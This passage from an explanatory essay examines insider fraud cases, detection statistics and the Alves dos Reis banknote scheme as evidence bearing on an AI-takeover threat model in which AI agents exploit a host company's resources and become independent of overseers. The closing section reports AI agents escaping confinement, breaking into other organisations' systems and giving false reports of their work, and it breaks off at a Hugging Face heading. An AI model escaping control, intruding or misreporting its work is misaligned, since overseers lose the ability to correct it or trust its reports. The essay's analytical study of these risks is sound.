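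Adoboli's methods resembled Kerviel's. He invented ETF trades with deferred settlement dates and recorded real futures trades late. He also entered false futures trades with a counterparty named only as "internal". A genuine internal trade is made with another desk, but UBS's system did not require a matching entry from that desk.

In April 2011 UBS moved the desk into a new division under a supervisor in New York. Reports of cancelled, amended and late ETF trades still went to the previous supervisor in London. The equivalent report for futures did not work until 26 August, and from then on only the desk's own traders received it.

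That summer, Adoboli's managers and the control staff had plenty of other evidence. The desk had earned $9 million in the whole of 2010, but it reported $21 million in the first quarter of 2011 and $52 million in the second. Managers expected some increase because they had raised the desk's limits, but revenue grew several times faster than the limits. In June and July the desk broke those limits four times. Once, Adoboli told his manager that he had made $6 million on a position of more than $200 million. The manager congratulated him and only later reminded him that he needed permission, according to the Swiss regulator FINMA's *UBS trading losses in London* (2012).

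From June, reconciliations showed differences that sometimes exceeded $1 billion. In August Adoboli persuaded the staff who verified profits that $1 billion of losses shown on the system were booking errors that he would soon correct. On 24 August a committee discussed another discrepancy, of 209 million Swiss francs, and decided that no money was at risk. Three weeks later UBS discovered the fraud. In November 2012 a jury convicted Adoboli of two counts of fraud and acquitted him of four counts of false accounting. The judge sentenced him to seven years in prison. The FSA fined UBS £29.7 million.

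### Cressey's three conditions

The American criminologist Donald Cressey gave the best-known explanation of such crimes in *Other People's Money* (1953), for which he interviewed prisoners who had abused positions of financial trust. He concluded that people abuse that trust when they have a financial problem they feel unable to share, see that they could secretly solve it by abusing their position, and excuse the act to themselves, for example by calling it borrowing. Later writers called these three conditions the fraud triangle.

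The secret problem distinguishes Cressey's theory from explanations based on greed or lax supervision. If he was right, someone with an easy opportunity but no such problem should stay honest, and fraud should begin soon after the problem does. Rusnak fits this well, since his false options date from about the time of his first large losses. So does Iguchi, whose fraud began with a small trading loss. But Kerviel's first known concealed position made money, and Crundwell, who bought horses and jewellery, had no known loss to cover up. Cressey could have counted a longing for higher status as a secret problem, and both would then fit the theory. But that would make the theory very hard to refute, because few employees lack that longing.

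Evidence about the excuses is weaker still, because it comes mostly from what offenders say after they are caught. Cressey also interviewed only convicted people, so he could not tell how many others had the same problem, opportunity and excuse but never stole. His theory focuses on the offender, treats the employer's failures only as opportunity, and does not explain why a manager would congratulate a trader for breaking a limit.

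### Do firms tolerate rule-breaking that pays?

In *Accounting for Greed*, the law professor Kimberly Krawiec (2000) argues that firms knowingly accept some rogue trading because preventing all of it would cost them too much profit.

Krawiec begins with traders' pay, which gives them a reason to take more risk than their employers allow. Rusnak's contract is a good example. He received 30% of his net trading profits above five times his salary. In 1999 his salary was $104,000, so a profit of $1 million would have earned him a bonus of $144,000. If he had lost $1 million, he would have got no bonus and might have lost his job. Losing $100 million would have been little worse for him, unless he went to prison. Krawiec argues that managers have a reason to let successful traders take these risks, since the managers share in the profits and the prestige.

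She gives two further reasons. The first is that people tend to commit more to a failing decision if they made it themselves. In an experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, subjects gave more money to a failing corporate division if they had originally chosen to fund it. A manager who hired and promoted a trader may similarly keep backing him. The second is that trading firms cultivate greed, risk-taking and independence because these traits make money, so discouraging them has a downside. When Salomon Brothers started paying up to half of employees' earnings in shares that they could not sell for five years, 20 of its 200 managing directors left, and the firm dropped the plan.

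If Krawiec is right, managers will be more lenient with traders who make more money, and they will forgive broken risk limits more readily than hidden losses. UBS fits the first prediction closely. According to FINMA, the bank gave Adoboli pay rises and bonuses and accepted him onto a junior management programme although he had clearly and repeatedly broken its rules. Allfirst's back-office staff also believed that managers sided with traders because traders earned the money.

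In *The Return of the Rogue*, Krawiec also describes Joseph Jett, a bond trader at the American firm Kidder Peabody. Between 1991 and early 1994, he reported profits of $264 million from a business that had never before made the firm more than $15 million in a year. The reported profits came from a fault in the accounting system, but his real trades had lost about $75 million. Kidder named him its "Man of the Year" for 1993. At National Australia Bank, four currency traders entered false trades and removed them during the hour between the end of the trading day and the start of the back office's checks. Krawiec says there is direct evidence that superiors there knew of trading violations.

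Other facts count against her theory, at least as a general one. The pay of Rusnak's superiors depended on the whole bank's profits, not on his trading, and the bank expected only $1 million to $2 million a year from all its currency trading, so they had little to gain personally by tolerating a large fraud. The bank also refused to spend $10,000 to stop a trader from supplying his own exchange rates, which it would have done if it had been weighing costs and benefits. The refusal looks more like ordinary penny-pinching by people who did not understand the risk. Dixon's controls were at least as weak, even though it made no money from Crundwell's dishonesty.

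Kerviel's case is mixed, because his managers forgave same-day bets but he expected them to stop him if they learned of his real profits. Together, the cases support Krawiec's view that firms tolerated broken limits and improbable profits. They provide much less support for the idea that firms knowingly accepted hidden losses, which brought them no benefit.

In 2000, Krawiec called for empirical tests of her theory. A proper test would compare how firms treat profitable and unprofitable traders who break the same rule. Studying more disasters cannot test the theory, because it leaves out the profitable rule-breakers whose managers stopped them.

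### Control balance theory

*Behavioural patterns in rogue trading* (Rafeld, Fritz-Morgenthal and Posch, 2017) applies a theory by sociologist Charles Tittle to Leeson, Kerviel and Adoboli. Tittle compared the control a person can exercise with the control others have over them. He expected people to conform most when the two are about equal. People with too little control may steal or rebel to escape their position, and people with too much may exploit others because little holds them back.

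Unlike Cressey and Krawiec, Tittle predicts that rule-breaking will change whenever this balance changes, even if the person's money problems and profits stay the same. In three of the cases the trader lost a direct supervisor, which allows a rough check of this prediction. Rusnak's supervisor left in autumn 1999, and Ray did not replace him, partly to save money. The hidden loss more than tripled the following year. Kerviel's concealed position grew about sixfold while his desk had no permanent manager. Adoboli's unauthorised trading was much smaller before his supervision moved to New York, and it grew enormously that summer.

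This pattern fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler view that people cheat more when nobody is watching. The timing isn't conclusive either, because Rusnak also gained his prime brokerage accounts in 1999, and hidden losses often grow anyway as traders make larger bets to recover them.

A more basic difficulty is deciding how much control a rogue trader has. Kerviel was a junior employee who had to obey his managers, which suggests he had too little, but he could also alter the records they relied on, which suggests he had too much. Tittle expects trouble in both situations, so almost any rogue trader can be made to fit his theory afterwards. To test it, researchers would have to measure the balance of control for many traders before anyone knew which of them would break the rules. For frauds in which supervisors took part, Rafeld uses a different theory, which also considers pressures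 from the organisation and the group.

### How often does an alarm mean fraud?

All three explanations may make managers look more foolish or more complicit than they were. An investigator who knows that a trader was a criminal can easily pick out the emails that should have exposed him. His colleagues saw the same emails among many others about honest mistakes. Blaming them fairly would require knowing how often such warnings turn out to involve fraud.

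That share may be tiny even if a fraudster sets off many alarms. Suppose a bank has 1,000 traders, one of them a fraudster. Each honest trader causes one large accounting difference a month, and the fraudster causes five. Staff then see 1,004 differences a month, and five of them (0.5%) come from fraud. A clerk who believed every explanation would be right more than 99% of the time.

Combining signs helps. Suppose the bank looks only at traders who also report profits that their permitted strategy could hardly produce, and that 1% of honest traders report such profits. About ten honest traders and the fraudster remain, so about one in eleven is guilty. Krawiec also thinks that several signs together deserve an investigation, though she accepts that cancelled trades are inevitable and that some people who avoid holidays are just keen.

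The inquiries into these frauds provide no real figure to replace the invented one. They started with the culprit and worked backwards, so they counted the alarms he had caused but not similar alarms caused by honest colleagues. The closest thing to a measurement is Société Générale's search after Kerviel's exposure, which found no similar fraud among the 315 employees it flagged. If the inspectors would have recognised any such fraud, the true rate among employees like these was probably below about 1%. However, the bank used broad criteria to flag employees, so the result is little evidence about more specific alarms, such as an unexplained difference of $1 billion.

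Even a rate of 0.5% doesn't justify ignoring alarms. If one alarm in 200 leads to a fraud that would otherwise cost $100 million, it is worth spending up to $500,000 on average to investigate each one. The checks that would have exposed Rusnak cost almost nothing by comparison. His colleagues could have settled the matter by telephoning the supposed counterparty, without having to judge whether his explanations sounded plausible. The objection is stronger for vague signs, such as rising profits, which take skilled people a long time to investigate.

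Hindsight also can't account for warnings written before the losses came to light. Allfirst's analyst identified the problem with the exchange rates in July 2000, when the hidden loss was less than half its final size. UBS's 2008 review listed weaknesses that Adoboli's case later exposed. In July 2011 the bank's internal auditors identified a significant problem with the system that sent alerts to supervisors, and managers had until 31 December to fix it. These warnings concerned faulty controls, so nobody had to suspect a particular trader to act on them.

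An insider can also make warnings about himself less informative. According to the FSA, junior staff at UBS had come to expect many discrepancies from Adoboli's desk, so they did not investigate them further or report them to managers. At Allfirst, Rusnak's breaches of credit limits were repeatedly classed as "trader errors". A reputation for sloppy paperwork protected both men because each new discrepancy looked like another mistake.

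## What exposes insider fraud, and how much is never found?

Allfirst and UBS eventually caught Rusnak and Adoboli, even though their colleagues had grown used to the discrepancies. A few notorious cases cannot show how insider fraud usually comes to light, or how much of it never does. Surveys of fraud investigators give a reasonable picture of detected fraud. Undetected fraud is much harder to estimate, and one of the more careful attempts relies on the sudden collapse of an audit firm.

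### What fraud examiners report

Between July and September 2025, ACFE surveyed certified fraud examiners online. It asked each to describe the largest occupational fraud they had investigated since January 2024. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. Of the 10,276 responses, ACFE could use 2,402.

The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection and cost $104,000. A third lasted six months or less, 22% lasted more than two years, and 5% lasted more than five. Leeson's and Kerviel's frauds each lasted more than two years, which puts them in roughly the longest-lasting fifth, though they were much shorter than Crundwell's. They were even more unusual for banking and financial services, where the median was only 8 months.

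Frauds by senior people lasted longer. The median was 8 months for ordinary employees, 14 for managers, and 23 for owners and executives. The famous cases roughly fit this pattern, because Crundwell, Hamanaka and Sachdeva held senior posts and Kerviel did not. By ACFE's figures, owners and executives also cost their organisations more per month, about $20,700 compared with $6,300 for employees, so they did not last longer by stealing more slowly. A likelier explanation is that they can override controls and their subordinates hesitate to question them, but the survey cannot confirm this.

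The median fraud lasted 12 months whether one person, two people or a larger group carried it out. An accomplice can help to hide a fraud but can also expose it, and perhaps the two effects cancel out. The median loss was larger for groups of three or more, at $324,000 compared with $55,000 for a lone offender.

The survey's design probably makes fraud look larger and longer-lasting than it usually is. About 29% of the examiners had investigated more than 20 cases in the previous two years, and each reported only the largest. Larger frauds in the sample also lasted longer. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds that ended within six months and $1.1 million for those that ran for more than five years. The typical fraud that examiners investigate may therefore last less than 12 months. The survey also leaves out cases in which nobody could identify the culprit.

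### Tips, audits and the police

More frauds came to light through tips than in any other way. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%.

| How the fraud came to light | Share of cases | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Examination of documents | 5% | 12 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
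| Accident | 4% | 12 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 months |
| Surveillance or monitoring | 2% | 6 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |
| News from the police | 2% | 24 months |
| Confession | 1% | 14 months |

ACFE concludes that active methods, such as surveillance, can uncover fraud up to four times faster than passive ones, such as waiting to hear from the police. But detection method and duration are only correlated, and differences between the frauds may account for more of the gap than the methods do.

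Suppose a company suffers 100 frauds. In 20 of them, staff steal goods from a warehouse and are caught on camera after six months. In the other 80, staff submit false invoices, which cameras cannot detect, and the police discover them after two years while investigating a supplier. Installing more cameras would not shorten any of the invoice frauds, even though surveillance caught frauds four times as fast as the police did. Frauds that the police discover first also tend to be older, because the company's own checks have already missed them.

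The shortest and longest durations are also based on few cases. ACFE had loss figures for only 34 frauds that surveillance exposed and 32 that the police reported. It gives two different median losses for the police cases, $890,000 in one place and $500,000 in another.

The figures on controls have similar problems. Organisations with surprise audits detected fraud after a median of 8 months, compared with 16 months for those without them. The medians were 8 months with compulsory leave or job rotation and 12 months without. But organisations with such controls also differ in other ways, such as size. About 32% of organisations with at least 100 employees had rules on leave or rotation, compared with 8% of smaller ones.

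A good control can also lower the median duration by uncovering more small frauds, without catching serious ones any sooner. Suppose a firm without surprise audits finds one serious fraud after 24 months. With the audits, it finds the same fraud after 24 months and two petty ones after four. The median falls from 24 months to four, although the serious fraud lasted just as long. Finding the petty frauds is still worthwhile.

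The examiners also reported that 84% of offenders had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, most often living beyond their means (39%). But nobody asked how many honest employees show the same signs, and the counts of alarms in inquiries after each famous fraud have the same weakness.

### Who reveals fraud at large companies

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined a different kind of fraud, in which a company misleads its own investors. They studied 216 alleged cases between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets, reading about 800 news items per case to identify who first brought the fraud to light. They did not always name the person the press had credited. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they named the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins,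 the employee widely known as the Enron whistleblower.

In about 30% of cases the company revealed the problem, usually after a change of managers or during a financial crisis. Outsiders or whistleblowers revealed the other 152 cases. According to Dyck and colleagues, employees revealed 17% of these, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) 14.5%, and journalists and industry regulators 13% each. Auditors revealed about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices such fraud, only 7%.

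Dyck and colleagues explain this pattern partly by who comes across the evidence. Employees may discover a fraud while doing their ordinary work, while an outside regulator has to search for it. Rewards also seem to matter. Under American law, someone who reports a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Such claims are most common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% in all others. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for some other features of the industries, although they could not rule out every alternative explanation.

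Employees and auditors who revealed frauds often suffered for it. Employees stayed anonymous in 45% of the cases they revealed. Of those who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Half of the auditors who revealed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds came to light another way.

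Whistleblowers may suffer less when the fraudster is deceiving the employer, because the employer should be glad to find out. When a company deceives investors, the managers who decide the whistleblower's future may be responsible for the fraud. But a profitable insider can have protectors too, as Rusnak did at Allfirst.

### How the famous insiders came to light

The exits in the famous cases fall into five groups.

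| What exposed the insider | What happened |
|---|---|
| Demands for cash | Barings could no longer meet the margin calls on Leeson's positions |
| An outside party's records | American Express noticed that a company was paying Sachdeva's personal bills |
| The insider's absence | A colleague saw a secret account's statements while Crundwell was on leave |
| A control in another department | Accountants calculating capital needs questioned Kerviel's trades, and a back-office supervisor had Rusnak's options checked |
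| Confession | Iguchi wrote to the president of his bank |

The groups overlap. Crundwell's absence mattered because it let someone else see the bank's records. The accountants' questions exposed Kerviel only after someone called Deutsche Bank. Except for Iguchi's confession, each discovery depended on information from an outside party that the insider did not control. In most cases, the host could have asked for it years earlier. Hamanaka is harder to classify, because regulators were already investigating the copper market when Sumitomo discovered his losses.

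Tips played a much smaller part in these cases than in the survey. The closest example was the clerk's report to Dixon's mayor. Tips were rare perhaps because insiders whose colleagues know what they are doing tend to get caught early, before the losses are large enough to make them famous. Hosts may also have received tips and failed to follow them up properly, as with the market's warnings about Rusnak and Hamanaka.

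### Estimating what nobody finds

Fraud examiners can describe the cases they have investigated, but they have little basis for estimating how much fraud nobody has noticed. When ACFE asked them how much organisations lose to fraud, they estimated 5% of revenue. This is an informed guess and does not indicate what share of fraud goes undetected.

To estimate that share, researchers need a group of organisations that suddenly came under much closer scrutiny. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies when the Enron scandal broke in late 2001. The scandal destroyed the firm, so its clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look for anything Andersen had missed. Journalists and short sellers were also looking for similar frauds.

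The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Since nobody expected Andersen to collapse, the later scrutiny could not have deterred anyone from starting these frauds.

The calculation is short. Let f be the share of companies committing fraud, which Dyck and colleagues assume was the same in both groups, and let d be the normal chance of detection. The share of ordinary companies at which a fraud comes to light is then f × d. If scrutiny of the former Andersen clients exposed every fraud, the share there is simply f. Dividing the two gives

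(f × d) ÷ f = d.

For example, imagine 1,000 former Andersen clients and 1,000 other companies, with 30 frauds in each group. Heavy scrutiny exposes all 30 at the former Andersen clients, and normal scrutiny exposes 10 at the other companies. Researchers can observe only the exposed frauds. Dividing 10 by 30 gives a detection rate of one third under normal scrutiny, so 20 frauds remain hidden at the other companies.

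Dyck and colleagues applied this method to four measures of misconduct. The table gives the number of cases in each group, worked out from their totals and ratios.

| Measure | 353 former Andersen clients | 2,404 other companies | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors detected | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
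| Shareholder lawsuits alleging securities fraud | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| Enforcement releases by the Securities and Exchange Commission | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

Their main estimate, that only about one in three corporate frauds comes to light, combines the top two rows and has a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. They prefer these measures because new auditors are better placed to find false accounts than, say, a secret agreement to fix prices. In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing this by one third suggests that about 10% were committing securities fraud, whether or not it was ever found.

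### How far to trust the estimate

The method depends on two assumptions. One is that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, which seems doubtful given Enron's fraud. Dyck and colleagues checked eight indicators of fraud for 1998 to 2000 and found no significant sign that Andersen's clients were worse. They also repeated the comparison for frauds found between 2004 and 2006, when the special scrutiny should have faded, and the two groups no longer differed significantly. The checks are sensible, but they rely on frauds that came to light and on scores calculated from published accounts, so they cannot fully rule out a difference in hidden fraud.

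The other assumption is that the scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients. It almost certainly did not, which makes the estimate of hidden fraud too low. If the 30 frauds in the example were only three quarters of the true number, each group would have had 40, and normal detection would have found a quarter of them rather than a third. The Enron scandal probably also led auditors to examine other companies more closely, which would again make normal detection look better than it was.

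There may also be a bias in the opposite direction, because a nervous new auditor might have insisted on correcting accounts that another competent auditor would have accepted. Such corrections would raise the count for former Andersen clients without revealing any hidden fraud, and make normal detection look worse than it was.

The small number of cases is a more obvious weakness. The lowest estimate, 0.29, rests on seven cases among former Andersen clients. When Dyck and colleagues left out communications and transport companies, they lost four of the seven cases and the estimate doubled to 0.59. Of the two estimates behind the headline figure, the one for corrected accounts was much steadier, staying between 0.30 and 0.40 whichever industry or region they excluded. But it is less clearly a measure of fraud, because companies can correct their accounts without having committed fraud.

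Other methods give very different results. Dyck and colleagues cite a statistical model with a broader definition of misconduct, in which 73% of chief executives manipulated their accounts and only 6% of the manipulation came to light. There is therefore no single figure for how much fraud is hidden, even in company accounts.

The Andersen study's most important limit for insider fraud is that it measured fraud by companies against investors, not by employees against their employers. Readers could easily apply the headline of the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* to both. Employers might find a larger share of fraud, because they have a stronger reason to look for theft than a dishonest company has to expose its own accounts. But analysts, journalists and short sellers all examine the published accounts of listed companies, while hardly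 anyone outside Dixon had reason to examine its sewer fund. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so the one-third figure cannot simply be applied to embezzlers and rogue traders.

### What selection does to the famous cases

We have no reliable detection rate for insider fraud, but the undetected cases still affect how we should read the known ones. Studying only detected frauds can create a selection effect, a distortion that arises when those frauds differ from the undetected ones. The median duration of 12 months, for example, describes only detected frauds. If employers eventually found every fraud, about half would be discovered within a year. If they found only a third, about a sixth of all frauds would be discovered in that time. The undetected two thirds would include frauds by people who stopped, retired or changed jobs, and by some who are still stealing.

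Selection also distorts the picture of how rogue traders' bets turn out. Of 100 gamblers doubling their stakes as in the earlier example with £350 million, about 68 would finish 100 rounds with a profit and about 32 would suffer a ruinous loss. They all took the same risks, but the losers are far more likely to face an official inquiry. Someone who studied only those inquiries would conclude that secret doubling always ends in disaster, and would miss the winners whom their employers promoted. Even a secret profit can expose a trader, though, as Kerviel was discovered through his efforts to hide his.

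Selection also makes controls look worse than they are, because a false trade that a clerk rejects on the first day leads to no inquiry or book. Many frauds that employers discover stay private too. In ACFE's survey, organisations did not refer 46% of cases to the police, and 35% of those organisations gave fear of bad publicity as a reason. Histories based on trials and official inquiries miss most such cases. The failures at Barings, Allfirst and UBS therefore show how controls can fail, but not how often.

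The same caution applies to the insiders' skill. Those who were caught may have been clumsier than those who were not, in which case the record understates what a careful insider can do. But they may instead have been greedier or unluckier, and no less skilful at concealment. These cases also cannot show that every insider eventually makes a mistake, because an insider who never made one would not appear in them.

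One well-documented fraud is enough to prove that something can happen, even if the case is unusual. Crundwell's thefts prove that one person can take more than a quarter of a city's budget for years without her colleagues noticing, and that such a fraud can last at least 21 years. To learn how many other treasurers are doing the same, someone would have to audit many towns chosen without prior suspicion.

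## Did any insider turn the employer's resources into lasting power?

Karnofsky's scenario, in which AI systems use a company's servers as a headquarters, requires the company to provide something that lasts. The human cases offer a rough test of this, since we know how each insider ended up. It helps to separate what an insider commands (whatever he can move by giving an order or making a false entry), what he keeps (whatever he can spend as his own), and what survives discovery (whatever nobody takes back).

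### Command, gain and survival

| Insider | Most he or she commanded | Compared with the host | Kept before discovery | After discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeson | $27bn of futures | about 44 times capital | Pay, with a $720,000 bonus proposed for 1994 | Six and a half years' prison sentence |
| Kerviel | €49bn of futures | about 1.5 times capital | Pay, with a €300,000 bonus agreed for 2007 | Prison sentence and €1m in damages |
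| Iguchi | about $1bn of bonds, sold to cover losses | about 0.5% of total assets | Pay | Four years' prison sentence |
| Hamanaka | 93% of the London exchange's copper stock | no direct comparison, but the company survived a $2.6bn loss | Uncertain | Eight years' prison sentence |
| Crundwell | $5.8m in her highest year | 28% of the budget, on average, in the last six years | $53.7m over two decades | Assets seized, and a prison sentence of almost 20 years |

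*Not Just One Man* compares Leeson's $27 billion position with Barings' reported capital of about $615 million. The $27 billion was the face value of the contracts he bet on, not money he held. Because the position was 44 times the bank's capital, a loss of only 2.3% of its value would have used up all of that capital. Kerviel's position would have had to lose about two thirds of its value to do the same to Société Générale. This difference is a large part of why Société Générale survived when Barings failed.

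The other comparisons are less exact. A bank's total assets are usually many times its capital, so the figure for Iguchi makes his share look small. Hamanaka's power is easier to see in the copper market than in Sumitomo's accounts.

The two traders who controlled the most resources kept very little of them. Leeson's proposed bonus came to about $27 for every million dollars of futures he held at the end, and Kerviel's to about €6 for every million euros. Crundwell controlled far less but could spend nearly everything she took. She lost that advantage when her fraud was discovered and US marshals took charge of seizing and selling her assets. According to Mathieson, these had included houses, stables and a $2 million motor home.

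The fraud gave her no power that outlasted her access to the city's accounts. But she had already spent two decades breeding and showing champion horses, and no court could undo that. If that was all she wanted, the fraud worked for most of her career.

### Why so little survived

These insiders' power consisted mostly of permissions. Exchanges accepted Leeson's orders because they came from Barings, and London sent him cash because he ran the Singapore office. He also gained influence inside the firm by inventing profits. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, managers at one point credited his arbitrage with more than 60% of Barings' worldwide derivatives revenue. That influence ended when people learned the truth. Hamanaka came closest to having power of his own, since he could move the world copper price. But copper fell by more than a quarter after Sumitomo announced his dismissal,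 which suggests that much of his power had been Sumitomo's credit.

The assets were also in the employer's name. Kerviel's hidden profit of about €1.5 billion belonged to the bank, and he could not report it, let alone withdraw it. Crundwell did buy property in her own name with stolen money, but a court could trace it. Her horses cost more than they won, so even if she had kept them, she would have needed the city's money to feed them.

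A trader who ruined his employer lost the money he traded with. Leeson could keep buying only while Barings could pay, and the size of his positions made it hard to stop. He held 85% of the open March contracts in Japanese government bond futures, too many to close without moving the price against himself.

Secrecy also made it hard for rogue traders to recruit allies. Kokotajlo's conquistadors gained allies with each victory, but a rogue trader cannot offer anyone a share of a hidden position without revealing it. Société Générale's inspectors found no collusion in Kerviel's close relationships with brokers or his wide network of contacts inside the bank, although they suspected his trading assistant. Daiwa's managers helped Iguchi continue his scheme after he confessed, but they did so to protect the bank and themselves.

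### Alves dos Reis and the Bank of Portugal

Artur Alves dos Reis made a much more ambitious attempt in 1925, but he was an outsider to both the Bank of Portugal and the firms that printed its notes. He forged the authority he needed. Murray Teigh Bloom's *O homem que roubou Portugal* contrasts him with the many white-collar criminals who abuse a position of trust inside a large organisation.

He had already used a company's own cash to buy it. *The Portuguese Banknote Case*, a history by the auction house Spink, describes how he took over Ambaca, a railway company in the Portuguese colony of Angola that held about $100,000 in cash. He paid for the shares with postdated cheques, then used the company's cash to cover them. He spent 54 days in jail for this in 1924, and while there he planned a larger scheme.

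The Bank of Portugal, which issued the country's banknotes, was a private company with the state as its largest shareholder. Wigan (2004), in *The Effects of the 1925 Portuguese Bank Note Crisis*, explains what attracted Reis to it. Nobody could exchange its notes for gold, so a new note cost only the printing. A former prime minister had told parliament that the Bank sometimes had notes printed secretly and kept them off its books. It had no department to check for duplicate serial numbers. Only the Bank could start proceedings against counterfeiters of its notes, and its shares were on sale on the Lisbon stock exchange, so anyone who bought control of the Bank could stop it from pursuing him.

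Reis forged contracts in which the Bank allowed the government of Angola to have notes printed and the government passed that right to him. In December 1924 a Dutch associate, Karel Marang, took the plan to Waterlow & Sons, a London printer that held the plates for the Bank's 500-escudo note. He told the chairman, Sir William Waterlow, that only the Bank's governor and deputy governor knew of the plan, because others would object. When Waterlow wanted the Bank's written permission, Marang offered to deliver the request and later produced a forged reply. The printer's representative in Lisbon wrote several times that the plan was illegal, but Waterlow dismissed his objections. Waterlow also wrote to the Bank directly, but the letter never arrived.

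The printer charged £1,500 for the first 200,000 notes, which had a face value of about £1 million. Marang ordered another 380,000 in July 1925. Reis's helpers used the notes to buy foreign currency on the black market. They also deposited the new notes at suburban bank branches and withdrew genuine ones from the same banks' head offices. When a suspicious bank manager sent one of the new notes to the Bank of Portugal, it replied that the note was good.

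By Wigan's estimate, Reis put about 100 million escudos into circulation, equal to 0.88% of Portugal's GDP. This increased the country's high-powered money (currency in circulation plus bank reserves) by 5.9%. All 580,000 notes would have come to about 2.6% of GDP.

### How close he came to control

In June 1925 Reis founded the Bank of Angola and Metropole. The law required the bank to have at least 20 million escudos of capital, which he could supply with his own notes. Over the summer he began buying shares in the Bank of Portugal.

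In early November, Reis had 10,000 of the 45,000 voting shares he needed to buy the Bank, or 22%, up from just over 7,000 in mid-September. These are Wigan's figures, and they don't support his claim that Reis came very close to buying it. Spink puts the requirement at half of 97,000 shares, which would leave Reis slightly further away. At his pace that autumn, Reis would have needed about another year and a half. He still had most of the second order of notes to spend, but buying faster would probably have raised the share price and attracted more attention.

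On 23 November the Lisbon newspaper *O Século* began a series of articles asking how the new bank could make enormous loans without taking deposits. The paper wrongly suspected a German plot to acquire Angola, but its question led investigators to look at the bank. Meanwhile, a teller at a money-changing firm in Porto noticed that the firm's brand-new notes were out of numerical order and that his employers were destroying paperwork. Reis had ordered the notes shuffled in October to make them less suspicious. The teller reported his concerns to the Bank of Portugal.

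The notes came from the Bank's own plates and printer, so inspectors could not tell them from genuine ones by looking. Over the weekend of 5 and 6 December, a team led by the Bank's governor checked the notes in Porto and found four pairs with matching serial numbers. Reis had copied existing numbers because he expected the Bank to notice any number it had never issued. Waterlow had also noticed the duplication, but Marang had told him that the notes would be overprinted "ANGOLA" for use in the colony, and another forged letter reassured him.

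Duplicates had been in circulation since February, but they could stay hidden for months and then turn up in a weekend because someone had to collect and compare enough notes to find them. The Bank had issued 600,000 genuine notes of this design. Suppose a shopkeeper has ten of them, picked at random, and ten of Reis's copies. Each of the 100 possible pairs has a 1 in 600,000 chance of matching, so the shopkeeper has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of holding a duplicate. If inspectors compare 1,000 genuine notes with 10,000 copies, they can expect about 17 matches.

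The Bank withdrew the whole series and exchanged every note for other currency, since it could not yet tell which were genuine. This made Reis's unspent notes worthless. Police arrested him on the ship bringing him back from Angola. While awaiting trial he forged more documents to implicate the Bank's directors, but the court was not convinced. In 1930 it sentenced him to 20 years, part of it in exile, by Spink's account. He left prison in 1945 and died poor ten years later.

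The Bank sued the printer in London. Casemine's *Waterlow & Sons Ltd v. Banco de Portugal*, a summary of the case, puts the Bank's loss at £1,098,822, of which it recovered £488,430 from the conspirators' liquidated assets. Waterlow & Sons argued that the Bank had lost only paper and ink, because it had replaced one set of inconvertible notes with another. In 1932 the House of Lords rejected this argument by three votes to two and ordered the printer to pay the remaining £610,392. The majority reasoned that each note gave its holder purchasing power backed by the Bank's assets. Reis's wealth therefore depended on the Bank's willingness to honour his notes, much as Leeson's positions depended on Barings' willingness to pay.

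The affair hurt the Portuguese state far more than it helped Reis. In May 1926 the army overthrew the republic, and Wigan argues that the scandal contributed by destroying confidence in the government. But the army had other grievances, and two coups had already failed in 1925 before anyone knew about the notes. Reis was in prison when the republic fell and gained nothing from the change of regime.

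### Living off a host and becoming independent of it

Unlike the five insiders, Reis used his gains to try to take over the overseer, the body that could expose and prosecute him. The insiders' power lasted only as long as their hosts supplied it. An insider could also try to become independent of both host and overseer by building up money, allies or a position that neither could take away. For an AI system, that would include having other computers to run on.

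Leeson, Kerviel, Iguchi, Hamanaka and Crundwell are evidence only that an insider can exploit an employer, sometimes on a very large scale. Several of them controlled some of the checks on their own work, but their superiors could have quickly taken that control away, and none of them controlled the regulators or courts.

Controlling the host would not have been enough to protect Reis either. He controlled Ambaca and still went to jail for how he had bought it. Controlling the Bank of Portugal would have protected him better, because the teller reported to the Bank and its governor led the search for duplicates. A governor who owed his job to Reis might have ignored the report. But *O Século* could have kept asking questions, and anyone with enough notes could still have found two with the same serial number.

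Marang came closest to independence. He spent less than a year in prison, then bought a legitimate business in France, where he died wealthy and respected in 1960. His case shows that a participant can keep some of the proceeds after such a scheme is discovered, but his private fortune gave him no power over the Bank or the Portuguese state.

A successful takeover might not appear in the record of frauds. If Reis had won his majority, the Bank could have recorded his notes as another of its secret issues, and he might now be known as a banker who invested in Angola. Like rogue traders whose secret bets paid off, people who succeeded this way would be missing from trials and inquiries, so their absence is only weak evidence that they are rare.

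## What have AI agents inside companies done without permission?

AI agents have left the environments their developers confined them to, broken into other organisations' computers and given false reports of their work, though nobody has reported one that gained the kind of independence Alves dos Reis tried to buy. The best-documented case took place in July 2026 at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

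### The break-in at Hugging Face

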